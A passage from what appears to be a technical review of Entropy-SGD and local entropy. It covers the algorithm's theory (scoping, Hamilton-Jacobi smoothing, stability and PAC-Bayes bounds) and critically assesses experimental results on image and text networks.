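The gradient formula holds for an average over the full distribution, and 20 steps may be far too few to reach it. *Deep Relaxation* proves that if the inner loop runs infinitely fast compared with the outer one, w follows exact gradient descent on −F. It also proves that the explorer approaches the right distribution exponentially fast if the loss plus the pull curves upward everywhere, which requires γ to exceed the size of the most negative curvature. At the endpoint of the digit network, this means γ above 0.46.

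In the digit experiments, γ started at 0.0001 and η′ was 0.1. Leaving momentum aside, each inner step pulls the explorer back by 0.001% of its distance from w, or about 0.02% over 20 steps. Along a flat direction, the influence of the explorer's starting point would take roughly 1/(η′γ) = 100,000 steps to fade. The explorer stays near w mainly because it takes so few steps, and the inner loop is close to 20 steps of plain SGD followed by an average. In the CIFAR-10 image experiments, γ started at 0.03, so the pull was 300 times stronger, but still only about 6% over 20 steps.

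The algorithm may still work. Averaging the points along an SGD path is an old and useful technique, and Chaudhari and colleagues noted its similarity to Entropy-SGD. But if Entropy-SGD performs well, that is only weak evidence for the theory of local entropy, because early in training the algorithm computes something rather different.

The same theory links Entropy-SGD to Elastic Averaging SGD, which trains many copies of a network around a common center. If the inner loop of Entropy-SGD samples properly, its average position over a long time equals the average position of many independent copies at one moment. Entropy-SGD can therefore run one copy for longer instead of running many in parallel. *Deep Relaxation* treats the two methods as equivalent for this reason, but the equivalence holds only in the limit of a very long inner loop or very many copies.

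### Scoping

Entropy-SGD raises γ during training, as Entropy-driven Monte Carlo does. After t updates,

γ(t) = γ₀(1 + γ₁)ᵗ

where γ₀ is the starting scope and γ₁ is the growth rate, usually 0.001. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried linear, quadratic and leveling-off schedules, with similar results.

In practice γ grew by modest amounts. With batches of 128 images, five passes through the digits give about 2,300 updates, which raise γ from 0.0001 to about 0.001. On CIFAR-10, ten passes raise it from 0.03 to about 1.5. By the end of that run, each inner step pulls the explorer back by about 15% of its distance, which is a substantial effect.

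Scoping causes a problem in step 6, where γ multiplies the size of the update. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate η as training goes on, so that the weights settle down. If γ grows tenfold while η falls tenfold, the two changes cancel and the outer steps don't shrink as intended. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore dropped γ from the outer update:

w ← w − η(w − μ)

The scope still limits how far the inner loop can move from w. Chaudhari (2018) notes in *A Picture of the Energy Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* that at η = 1 the new rule just replaces w with μ. The algorithm is then a series of short, tethered SGD runs, each starting from the average of the one before.

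Chaudhari and colleagues recommend choosing γ so that γ(w − μ) is about as large as an ordinary SGD gradient. This practical rule is meant to keep the updates at a sensible size and has no direct connection to the width of the valleys that Entropy-SGD is designed to find.

### A sharp valley against a wide one

A single valley is simple enough to calculate exactly how local entropy trades depth against width. It helps to bring back β and to normalize F so that it has the same scale as the loss:

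u(w) = −(1/β) log ⟨exp(−βL(w + s))⟩

Here the average is over Gaussian steps s with variance 1/(βγ) in each direction. Up to a constant, u equals −F/β, so a lower u is better. If the loss is the same everywhere, u equals the loss.

Now let w be at the center of a quadratic valley with loss L₀ at the bottom and curvatures hᵢ. The average splits into one factor for each direction, and each factor is a standard Gaussian integral equal to √(γ/(γ + hᵢ)). Taking logarithms gives

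u = L₀ + (1/2β) Σ log(1 + hᵢ/γ)

The first term is the depth of the valley, and the second penalizes narrowness. Chaudhari uses essentially this expansion, without the factor of ½, to define the width of a minimum.

Suppose β = 1 and there are two one-dimensional valleys. The sharp valley has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 1,000, and the wide valley has a loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1.

| γ | Score of the sharp valley | Score of the wide valley | Preferred valley |
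|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.85 | Wide |
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Wide |
| 580 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.50 | Sharp |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Sharp |

At γ = 1, the neighborhood is much wider than the sharp valley, so most of it is high on the valley's walls. At γ = 10,000, the neighborhood fits inside both valleys, so only their depth matters. Local entropy favors the wide valley when γ is below about 580 and the sharp, deeper valley when γ is above it.

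If γ rises past the switching point during training, the objective ends up favoring the sharp valley. As with coupled annealing, scoping then helps only if w is already in the wide valley and can't get out.

The preference also depends on β, because the penalty for narrowness is divided by β. At γ = 1 and β = 10, the sharp valley is preferred because it has the lower score, 0.35 compared with 0.53 for the wide one. With γ still at 1, the wide valley is preferred when β is below about 6.2.

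In a real network, the penalty adds up over all directions. Each direction with curvature above γ adds at least 0.35 at β = 1, so 2,000 such directions add at least 693. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. At β = 1, the penalty would therefore far outweigh the loss, and the network might learn nothing. Balancing the two requires a larger β, but the formula doesn't determine its value.

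Away from the center, smoothing also makes the valley's walls gentler. A curvature of h in the loss becomes a curvature of

hγ/(h + γ)

in u. At γ = 1, a curvature of 1,000 becomes 0.999 and a curvature of 1 becomes 0.5. However sharp the original valley, its smoothed curvature stays below γ. The center stays where it was, so for a single bowl, local entropy changes the shape of the landscape without moving its minimum.

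### Local entropy as spreading heat

*Deep Relaxation* connects this smoothing to a well-studied equation. Let t = 1/γ and think of it as time, so that t = 0 is the original loss and a larger t means more smoothing. The normalized objective then satisfies the viscous Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

∂u/∂t = −½‖∇u‖² + (1/2β)Δu, with u = L at t = 0

Δu is the sum of the curvatures of u over all directions. The first term on the right lowers the surface wherever it slopes, and fastest where it is steepest, which pushes the walls of a valley outward. The second term, the viscosity, raises the bottoms of valleys and lowers the tops of hills. The slope is zero at the bottom of a valley, so only the second term acts there. With β = 1, the bottom of the sharp valley above starts to rise at a rate of 500, and the bottom of the wide one at 0.5.

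The equation looks difficult because of the squared slope, but a substitution known as the Cole-Hopf transformation removes it. Define v = exp(−βu). Differentiating v and substituting the equation for u gives

∂v/∂t = (1/2β)Δv

This is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a solid. Its solution at time t is an average of the starting temperature, weighted by a Gaussian of variance t/β, the same average that appears inside the logarithm of u.

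Local entropy can be pictured as heat spreading through the space of weights. Each setting of the weights is first heated according to exp(−βL), so low-loss settings are hot. The heat then spreads for a time 1/γ, and local entropy reflects the resulting temperature at w. The sharp valley cools almost at once, like a thin hot wire, while the wide valley keeps its heat, like a large warm slab. Scoping runs this process backward, from a heavily blurred landscape toward the original one.

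Solving the equation on a grid is impossible for a network, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights. The inner loop of Entropy-SGD avoids the grid by estimating the slope of u only at the current w. The equation is useful mainly because mathematicians already know a great deal about its solutions.

*Deep Relaxation* also uses related mathematics to prove that a modified algorithm does at least as well as SGD. The algorithm adds a correction to every SGD step, chosen to minimize the expected final loss plus a penalty on the size of the corrections. Plain SGD is the case with no corrections, so the best corrections can't do worse. Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues present this as a rigorous justification for scoping. That seems to overstate the result, because computing the best corrections requires solving another equation over the whole space of weights,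 which Entropy-SGD doesn't do.

### The limit without noise

As β grows, the noise and the viscosity vanish. The settings with the lowest combined loss and distance penalty then dominate the average inside u, and the objective becomes

u(w) = min over w′ of [L(w′) + (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²]

Mathematicians call this the Moreau envelope of L, and *A Hamilton-Jacobi-based Proximal Operator* (Osher, Heaton and Wu Fung, 2022) cites a classical result that u approaches it uniformly if L and its slope are both bounded.

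The envelope has the same global minimizers as the loss. Choosing w′ = w gives u(w) ≤ L(w), and u is never below the minimum of L, so the two functions have the same minimum value. u(w) reaches this value only if both of its terms are as small as possible. The second term is then zero, so w′ = w and w minimizes L. Without noise, width therefore has no effect on which points are global minimizers. The quadratic formula leads to the same conclusion, since its penalty for narrowness disappears as β grows.

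The envelope can favor depth more strongly than the loss does. Suppose the bottoms of the sharp and wide valleys are 10 units apart. From the bottom of the wide valley, the penalty for reaching the bottom of the sharp one is (γ/2) × 100. When γ is below 0.01, this penalty is less than the 0.5 reduction in loss, so the best w′ is in the sharp valley. *Global Solutions to Nonconvex Problems by Evolution of Hamilton-Jacobi PDEs* (2022) uses this effect to find global minima. Its method makes γ small enough that the envelope's minimizers are global minimizers of the objective, and estimates the gradient by random sampling.

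The noise-free version can still change where training ends up. *Deep Relaxation* proves that, in one dimension, the region around a minimum where the loss curves upward gets wider as t grows from zero. For small t, local minima keep their positions and values, but for larger t some vanish. A wide valley could therefore become easier to reach or harder to leave even though its score stays the same. An inner loop of a few gradient steps is also unlikely to find a distant sharp valley, even if that valley scores well under the exact formula.

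Training never quite reaches this limit because random batches make the gradients noisy. *Deep Relaxation* counts this noise as part of the temperature, along with any noise the algorithm adds. But batch noise varies with the weights and is stronger in some directions than others, so a single β describes it only roughly.

### Smoothness and stability

Chaudhari and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that Entropy-SGD should generalize better than SGD. They first show that local entropy is smoother than the loss, then apply a theorem that links smoothness to generalization.

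Suppose the slope of L is at most G and its curvature is at most S in size. By the lemma, −F then has a slope of at most G/(1 + c/γ) and a curvature of at most S/(1 + c/γ), for some small positive c. The lemma assumes that no eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −2γ − c and c at any setting of the weights.

The proof treats the loss near w as quadratic. Smoothing then multiplies the slope along each eigenvector by γ/(γ + h), where h is the curvature in that direction. At γ = 1, the factor is 1/11 for h = 10, but 2 for h = −0.5, and it grows without limit as h approaches −1. The proof's assumption excludes every curvature that would make the factor too large. The proof also does not account for how the factor changes with w.

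The second step relies on a 2015 theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer about stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one of its N training examples hardly changes the loss of the resulting network on any example. The expected gap between training and test loss is then small as well. For SGD with T steps and a learning rate that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, the gap is at most about

(1/N) G^(1/(1+S)) T^(S/(1+S))

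A smaller S means slower growth with T. With N = 60,000, T = 100,000 and G = 1, the bound is about 0.0053 for S = 1 and 0.0008 for S = 0.5. Substituting the lemma's smaller constants gives the comparison that Chaudhari and colleagues published, which is accurate when S is small:

bound for Entropy-SGD ≲ (G/T)^(S(1 − 1/(1 + c/γ))) × bound for SGD

The upper bound on the gap is therefore smaller for Entropy-SGD whenever T is greater than G, if both algorithms converge in the same number of steps. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, though, and the large outer learning rates used in practice don't meet the theorem's condition.

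The assumption about eigenvalues is the more serious problem. Chaudhari and colleagues call it "admittedly unrealistic", since most of the eigenvalues they measured were almost zero. They expected the conclusion to hold approximately if the assumption was violated only to some extent. But if the curvature of the loss varies continuously, no eigenvalue can change from positive to strongly negative without passing through the range the assumption forbids. A loss that has a minimum and satisfies the assumption must then curve upward everywhere, forming a single bowl. The argument therefore excludes losses with several valleys, which Entropy-SGD was designed to handle.

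*Deep Relaxation* uses the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to improve part of the argument, with no assumption about eigenvalues. It shows that if the curvature of the loss along a weight is at most C everywhere, the curvature of u along that weight is at most Cγ/(C + γ). This limits only upward curvature, so hills and ridges could still become sharper. The stability theorem needs a limit in both directions.

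*Characterizations of inexact proximal operators* (2026) derives upper and lower limits on the curvature of u when γ is large enough. The limits apply to losses that become convex after adding a suitable quadratic bowl, and they don't depend on the amount of noise. (Dziugaite and Roy, who measure smoothness on F without dividing by β, argue that the smoothing fails at the noise levels used in practice.) Suppose the digit network's curvatures stayed between −0.46 and 40 everywhere. At γ = 1, the curvatures of u would lie between −0.85 and 0.98, so the landscape would be about 40 times smoother by this measure. At γ = 0.5, the lower limit would drop to −5.75, and at γ = 0.46 or below, the result would give no lower limit. The digit experiments used a γ of about 0.001 or less, far below the range where this guarantee applies.

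## Tests of Entropy-SGD on deep networks

The theory offers no guarantee at the settings that Entropy-SGD uses in practice, so the case for the algorithm depends on experiments, of which there have been two main rounds. In 2016, Chaudhari and colleagues compared it with the standard optimizers of the time on five networks and found about the same error on images and slightly better predictions on text. In a 2020 study, revised in 2021, Pittorino and colleagues tested it on newer image networks and found lower error on most of them. All of these networks are small by the standards of 2026.

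### The 2016 tests on images

Two of the five networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the other was a version of LeNet, a small network that scans images with filters. The baseline optimizer, Adam, is a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. It ran for 100 epochs, or passes over the training images. Entropy-SGD ran for five epochs with K = 20 inner steps per update, which is also 100 effective epochs.

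The third network, All-CNN, has about 1.6 million weights and classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. Entropy-SGD was compared with a strong baseline, SGD with momentum, whose error of 7.71% was well below the 9.08% that All-CNN's designers had reported after 350 epochs. The last two networks predict text.

| Network and data | Entropy-SGD | Baseline | Effective epochs, Entropy-SGD | Epochs, baseline |
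|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.37 ± 0.03% | 1.39 ± 0.03% (Adam) | 120 | 66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.50 ± 0.01% | 0.51 ± 0.01% (Adam) | 80 | 100 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 7.81 ± 0.09% | 7.71 ± 0.19% (SGD) | 160 | 180 |
| Word-level, Penn Tree Bank | 77.7 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 0.3 (SGD) | 25 | 55 |
| Character-level, *War and Peace* | 1.217 ± 0.005 | 1.226 ± 0.01 (Adam) | 25 | 40 |

Entropy-SGD and SGD perform about equally well on image classification. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, so the three differences in error amount to two, one and ten images. The ten-image difference favors SGD, but SGD's own results varied by about 19 images between runs.

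The epoch counts are less precise than they appear. According to the text, both methods had a schedule of 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, and Adam had 50 on *War and Peace*. The counts below these may be the epochs at which runs reached their reported error, but that can't explain a count of 120 on a schedule of 100. In any case, Entropy-SGD was not consistently faster on images. Its running time was slightly shorter than Adam's for LeNet and slightly longer for the fully connected network.

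The MNIST comparison also changed both the optimizer and the amount of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage overfitting. Each unit had a 50% chance of being off with Adam, but Chaudhari and colleagues lowered this for Entropy-SGD to 15% in the fully connected network and 25% in LeNet. Adam might have done just as well with less dropout, so the results don't show whether searching for wide valleys reduces the need for other help against overfitting. Entropy-SGD had no advantage on CIFAR-10, where it kept the original dropout.

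Chaudhari and colleagues also noticed that Entropy-SGD's error fell steadily, with almost none of the long plateaus common with SGD. They took this as a sign that local entropy has a smoother landscape than the loss. A simpler explanation is that each update moves to an average of recent positions, which removes much of the noise that keeps SGD from reaching the bottom of a valley until its learning rate drops.

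### The 2016 tests on text

The results on text are better. The Penn Tree Bank contains about a million words of text, with a vocabulary of 10,000, and the task is to predict each word from the ones before it. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 78 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 78 equally likely words. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words, with 66 million weights.

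SGD reached a test perplexity of 78.6 in 55 epochs, while Entropy-SGD reached 77.7 in 25 effective epochs (five outer epochs with K = 5). The difference in perplexity is probably real, because it is several times the spread between runs, but it is small. The average loss per word fell only from 4.364 to 4.352. The reduction in passes over the data is more useful.

The character-level network learned to predict the next letter or symbol in *War and Peace*, which has about 3 million characters. Chaudhari and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient in Adam with the local-entropy gradient. The score improved by 0.009, which is about the size of the spread between runs. The scores, reported as perplexities of about 1.2, are more likely to be losses, because a perplexity of 1.2 would mean that a small network almost always predicted the next character correctly. If they are losses, the perplexity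 was about 3.4 for both methods.

The tuning makes these gains harder to interpret. Momentum was 0.9 in the image tests, but Chaudhari and colleagues had to tune it separately for text and describe this as crucial. On the Penn Tree Bank, they used a momentum of 0.5 for Entropy-SGD and none for SGD, which did not train well with it. In the character test, the corresponding setting was 0.5 for the new method and 0.9 for ordinary Adam. The learning-rate schedules on the Penn Tree Bank also differed, since the SGD baseline followed an existing recipe while Entropy-SGD cut its outer learning rate tenfold at every epoch after the third. Some of the saving could come from this faster schedule.

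It is also doubtful that local entropy produced the gain. On the Penn Tree Bank, γ stayed at 0.001 and the inner learning rate was 1, so over the five inner steps the pull moved the weights only about 0.5% of the way back toward w. As in the digit experiments, the inner loop was close to plain SGD followed by an average. A baseline that averaged its weights in a similar way without the pull would have tested the theory better.

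### Plain SGLD

The inner loop of Entropy-SGD uses SGLD, so Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether SGLD would do as well on its own. They searched for good settings and trained with it for far longer than with Entropy-SGD. SGLD reached 0.63% error with LeNet after 300 epochs and 9.89% with All-CNN after 500, compared with 0.50% and 7.81% for Entropy-SGD. For text, they cited another group's SGLD results, including a perplexity of 94.0 on the Penn Tree Bank.

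This result makes it unlikely that Langevin noise alone explains how well Entropy-SGD performs. It is weak evidence for local entropy, though, because ordinary SGD and Adam beat SGLD by almost the same margins. The comparison mostly shows that SGLD was hard to use well in 2016.

### Parle

Chaudhari, Baldassi and colleagues (2017), in *Parle*, combined Entropy-SGD with coupled copies of a network. They first trained six copies of All-CNN separately on CIFAR-10, and each had an error of about 8%. Averaging their weights gave a network with an error of 89.9%, no better than guessing. The copies had learned similar filters in different orders, so averaging combined unrelated filters. After the researchers reordered the filters to match as well as possible, the averaged network's error fell to 18.7%. This suggested that copies kept aligned throughout training could be merged into one good network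 at the end.

Parle keeps them aligned with the elastic pull of Elastic Averaging SGD. It minimizes

Σ [−F(wᵃ, γ) + (γ′/2)‖wᵃ − w̃‖²], summed over the copies wᵃ,

where F is local entropy, w̃ is the center, and γ′ is the strength of the pull toward it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Each copy takes 25 inner steps, as in Entropy-SGD but without added noise, and keeps a running average.
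2. Each copy moves toward its own running average and toward the center.
3. The center moves to the average of the copies.

Both pulls grow stronger during training, with γ rising from 0.01 to at most 1 and γ′ from 1 to at most 10. As a result, the copies end up close together, and the center serves as the final network. The copies need to communicate only once per round. On the researchers' machine, an exchange took 2.8 milliseconds and processing a batch took 528 milliseconds.

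The main tests used wide residual networks, which were among the best image networks of the time. SVHN is a set of about 600,000 images of house numbers.

| Network and data | Parle | Elastic Averaging SGD | Entropy-SGD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.44% | 0.48% | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3.24% | 4.38% | 4.23% | 4.29% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 17.64% | 21.36% | 19.05% | 18.85% |
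| Smaller wide residual network, SVHN | 1.68% | 1.57% | 1.64% | 1.62% |

With three copies, Parle's error was more than a percentage point below SGD's on both CIFAR datasets. SGD used the same three processors and took a similar time (355 minutes on CIFAR-10, against 400 for Parle), so extra hardware doesn't explain the difference. But many of the figures come from single runs, and the network's designers had reached 3.89% on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Compared with that result, Parle's gain would be only 0.65 points. On SVHN, Parle was slightly worse than SGD. With eight copies, Parle's error on CIFAR-10 rose to 3.77%.

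The table also includes Entropy-SGD by itself, which again performed about as well as SGD. It was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Neither of Parle's two ingredients alone produced its success on the CIFAR datasets.

The most surprising test gave each copy only part of the training data. With All-CNN on CIFAR-10, SGD had an error of 6.15% when trained on all the images and 10.96% when trained on a random quarter of them. Six copies under Parle, each with a quarter of the images, reached 6.08% in about half the time SGD took on the full set. A copy could learn about images outside its own quarter only through the pull toward the center, so the pull evidently carries a lot of information. With all the images, Parle reached 5.18%, but it took 75 minutes, compared with 37 for SGD. The paper claims a two- to fourfold speedup, which presumably refers to the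 time needed to reach a given error, not the time for a complete run.

### Two measures of flatness

None of these tests measured whether Entropy-SGD had found wider valleys than SGD. Pittorino and colleagues set out to do so, using two measures. Let E(w) be the fraction of training examples that a network with weights w gets wrong. The first measure, normalized local entropy, is

φ(w, r) = (1/N) log p(w, r),

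where N is the number of weights and p(w, r) is the fraction of settings within distance r of w whose training error is no higher than E(w). If every setting in that ball is at least as good as w, then p = 1 and φ = 0. In a sharp valley, φ drops quickly as r grows. Because of the division by N, small differences matter. With 7,056 weights, a value of −0.001 means that only one setting in about 1,160 is as good as w.

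This version, φ, is a purer measure of width than the F that Entropy-SGD maximizes, because it is measured relative to each network's own training error. F also increases when the loss at w is lower.

The second measure is local energy, the average rise in training error when random noise changes the weights:

δE(w, σ) = ⟨E(w′)⟩ − E(w), with w′ᵢ = wᵢ(1 + σzᵢ)

Each zᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1. At σ = 0.5, a weight of 0.2 typically changes by about 0.1, and a weight of 2 by about 1. Local energy is easy to estimate, even for a large network, by perturbing the weights many times and counting the errors. Jiang and colleagues had found it to be among the best predictors of test error in a large 2019 comparison of candidate measures.

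Local entropy and local energy can disagree. Suppose w makes no training errors. In one neighborhood of w, a tenth of the settings also make none and the rest get half the training examples wrong. In another, every setting other than w gets 1% of the examples wrong. The first neighborhood has higher local entropy because it contains many perfect settings, but it also has higher local energy, since the error rises by an average of 45 percentage points, compared with 1 in the second. Pittorino and colleagues expected the measures to agree in practice unless the landscape was very rough.

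### A committee machine that sorts dresses from coats

To check this, they needed a network small enough for belief propagation to estimate its local entropy. They chose a committee machine with 784 inputs and nine hidden units, and trained it to tell dresses from coats using 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They converted every pixel to +1 or −1. They also kept the length of the weight vectors fixed, so that no algorithm's solution could look flatter just because its weights were larger.

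They compared five training methods, each from 50 random starts: fast and slow SGD, fast and slow replicated SGD with ten copies, and Entropy-SGD. Slow SGD increased the scale of the network's outputs more gradually than fast SGD, and slow replicated SGD raised γ more gradually than the fast version.

Local entropy, local energy and test error all ranked the methods in the same order. Slow SGD found flatter solutions than fast SGD, and the methods based on local entropy found even flatter ones, with lower test error. When Pittorino and colleagues used only fast SGD and varied the amount of dropout, more dropout also gave higher local entropy and lower test error, although the training did not optimize local entropy.

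This is good evidence that the two measures capture the same property, at least in a small network. It is weaker evidence that Entropy-SGD is a better way to train, because the methods had different learning rates and stopping rules. Fast SGD stopped as soon as it made no training errors, while slow SGD continued until its loss was almost zero. Some of the difference in flatness may come from longer or gentler training.

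### Newer image networks at equal data passes

For deep networks, Pittorino and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving each method about the same number of passes over the data. SGD trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, for 160 epochs. Entropy-SGD trained it for 32 outer epochs with K = 5, which is also 160 effective epochs. Replicated SGD divided the same total among three copies of the network. The hardest dataset, Tiny ImageNet, contains small pictures in 200 classes.

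| Data | Network | SGD or other baseline | Replicated SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated SGD, full budget per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 16.5% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.1% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 2.1% | 2.2% | Not tested | 1.8% |
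| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 13.8% | 13.5% | Not tested | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 19.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 41.4% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 38.9% |

Entropy-SGD had a lower test error than the baseline on all six networks tested. Most of the gains are much larger than the spread between runs, which was 0.2 to 0.4 points for the small network, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Replicated SGD improved on the baseline in six of eight cases and was 0.1 points worse in the other two, effectively a tie.

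In the last column, each copy makes as many passes over the data as the baseline does, so the total computation is three times as large. This is a sensible way to use three processors in parallel, since it takes about as long as training one network. But the column doesn't show that coupling the copies uses the extra computation better than training one network for longer would. For ResNet-110, replicated SGD lowered the error by only 0.2 points at equal computation and by 1.1 with the full budget per copy. On the small network and DenseNet-121, Entropy-SGD did slightly better than the full-budget replicated runs, with a third of the computation.

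Pittorino and colleagues call this the first consistent improvement of Entropy-SGD over SGD on images, and they credit a better training schedule. They used fewer inner steps than in 2016 and raised γ tenfold over a run. They also found it important to lower the learning rate only after the training error stopped falling. Entropy-SGD was still harder to tune than replicated SGD. For replicated SGD, they could set the starting γ automatically by balancing the loss against the distance between copies. For Entropy-SGD, they sometimes had to choose it by hand, though only its order of magnitude mattered.

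They say that they did not aim for the best achievable results. For instance, they trained PyramidNet for 300 epochs, while the best published recipe used 1,800. The gains from Entropy-SGD tend to be smallest where the baseline is strongest. It gained 0.2 points on ResNet-110, which they trained with its designers' original recipe, and 1.0 points on ResNet-18, for which they used a deliberately simple recipe.

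The ResNet-18 baseline in particular had a lot of room for improvement. *Entropy-MCMC* (Li and Zhang, 2023) reports 94.87% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, an error of 5.1% compared with the baseline's 13.1%. Entropy-SGD lowered the 5.1% to 4.9%. The two groups may have used different versions of the network and evaluated it differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Entropy-SGD seems more likely to improve a well-tuned network on CIFAR-10 by about 0.2 points than by 1.0.

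### Were the solutions flatter?

Nobody can compute local entropy for networks of this size, so Pittorino and colleagues used local energy instead. For ResNet-18, they averaged the rise in training error over 1,000 random perturbations at each noise level. The rise was smaller for Entropy-SGD and replicated SGD than for SGD across a wide range of noise levels. Results were similar for other networks.

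They also looked for the connection in 14 networks trained without local entropy, which came from a public competition on predicting test error. The networks had the same architecture but differed in dropout, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). At σ = 0.5, the correlation between local energy and test error was 0.90. This is strong, but the networks are few, and dropout and weight decay could each have lowered both local energy and test error without one causing the other.

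The comparison works only between networks with nearly equal training errors. Pittorino and colleagues found no correlation between flatness and test error when the training errors differed. Local energy can therefore help to choose among networks that fit the training data equally well, but it can't rank networks in general.

### Do wide valleys lie deeper or higher?

In 2016, Chaudhari and colleagues observed that Entropy-SGD always ended with a lower training loss than SGD. They inferred that wide valleys lie deeper than the places where SGD gets stuck. On MNIST, however, the lower dropout used with Entropy-SGD could also explain the lower loss, since a network fits its training data more easily with fewer units switched off.

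In the Parle experiments, by contrast, SGD ended with a training error of 0.01% or less on CIFAR-10, while Entropy-SGD and two versions of Parle ended between 0.6% and 5%, according to the figures in Chaudhari's thesis. Chaudhari, Baldassi and colleagues concluded that flat minima may have a higher training loss and still generalize better. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a review of optimizers, repeats this account and describes Entropy-SGD as accepting a higher training loss.

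In later runs by Pittorino and colleagues, Entropy-SGD's final training loss was not consistently lower or higher than SGD's. It was lower for ResNet-50 (0.006 against 0.04) and ResNet-110, but higher for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 (0.2 against 0.1). Entropy-SGD had lower test error on all four networks, so its advantage on test data didn't depend on whether it fit the training data better or worse than SGD.

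### Tests by other groups

Baldassi and Zecchina, who helped develop local entropy, took part in all three main studies, so an outside test is especially useful. Li and Zhang compared their own sampling method with Entropy-SGD. Besides the small gain on CIFAR-10, Entropy-SGD raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 76.49% with SGD to 77.45%.

Entropy-SGD also helped networks detect unfamiliar images. Li and Zhang tested whether trained networks were less certain about house numbers from SVHN than about the photographs they had trained on. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the chance that a random house number got a higher uncertainty score than a random photograph was 72% with SGD and 79% with Entropy-SGD. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the chance was 98% with SGD, and Entropy-SGD raised it by less than half a percentage point.

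In this test, plain SGLD was more accurate than Entropy-SGD (95.47% against 95.11% on CIFAR-10 and 78.79% against 77.45% on CIFAR-100), which reverses the 2016 result. The evaluation method probably matters, because the 2016 tests scored a single network, whereas Li and Zhang averaged predictions over several settings of the weights collected during training. Averaging suits a sampler such as SGLD, which is meant to produce a varied collection of good settings.

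No larger-scale replication of Entropy-SGD appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025), Bruno, Hwang and colleagues reprint Li and Zhang's results for Entropy-SGD instead of rerunning it. They leave it out of their larger tests, which use WebVision, a set of web photographs with unreliable labels, and ViT-B/16, a pretrained image transformer. They also point out that Entropy-SGD doubles the memory needed for the weights, a drawback for very large networks. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) restates the original algorithm. The largest network in all these tests of Entropy-SGD is still the 2016 text network, which has 66 million weights.

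## Random labels, thermal noise and the PAC-Bayes reading

Dziugaite and Roy proved that maximizing local entropy minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on a randomized classifier's expected error on new data. They also showed that Entropy-SGD violates one of the bound's conditions and can memorize random labels at its usual settings.

### Local entropy inside an error bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A randomized classifier draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it labels an input. A PAC-Bayes bound compares Q with a second distribution P, the prior, which one has to fix before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every Q satisfies

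L_true(Q) ≤ [L(Q) + (λL_max/M)(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2λ))

Here L(Q) is the average training loss, L_true(Q) is the average loss on new examples from the same source, M is the number of training examples, and L_max is the range of the loss. The constant λ can be any number above 1/2, chosen in advance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same, and large when Q concentrates on weights that are improbable under P.

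In words, the true loss is at most the training loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, all scaled up somewhat. Suppose there are 60,000 examples, the loss counts errors, the training error is 2%, λ = 5 and δ = 0.05. If the divergence is 500, the true error is at most 6.9%, but if it is 50,000, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

To bring in local entropy, Dziugaite and Roy take P to be a Gaussian centered at w with variance 1/(βγ) in each direction, and set β = M/(λL_max). The proof then has three steps:

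1. The only part of the bound that depends on Q is L(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β, so the best Q minimizes βL(Q) + KL(Q‖P).
2. Let Q* be the distribution proportional to P(w′)exp(−βL(w′)). Then βL(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − log⟨exp(−βL)⟩, where the average is over P. A divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at Q = Q*.
3. The remaining term, −log⟨exp(−βL)⟩, is β times the smoothed loss u(w), which equals −F(w, γ) up to a constant.

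Substituting this into the bound gives

L_true(Q*) ≤ [u(w) + log(1/δ)/β] / (1 − 1/(2λ))

Only u(w) depends on w, so the prior mean with the highest local entropy gives the lowest bound.

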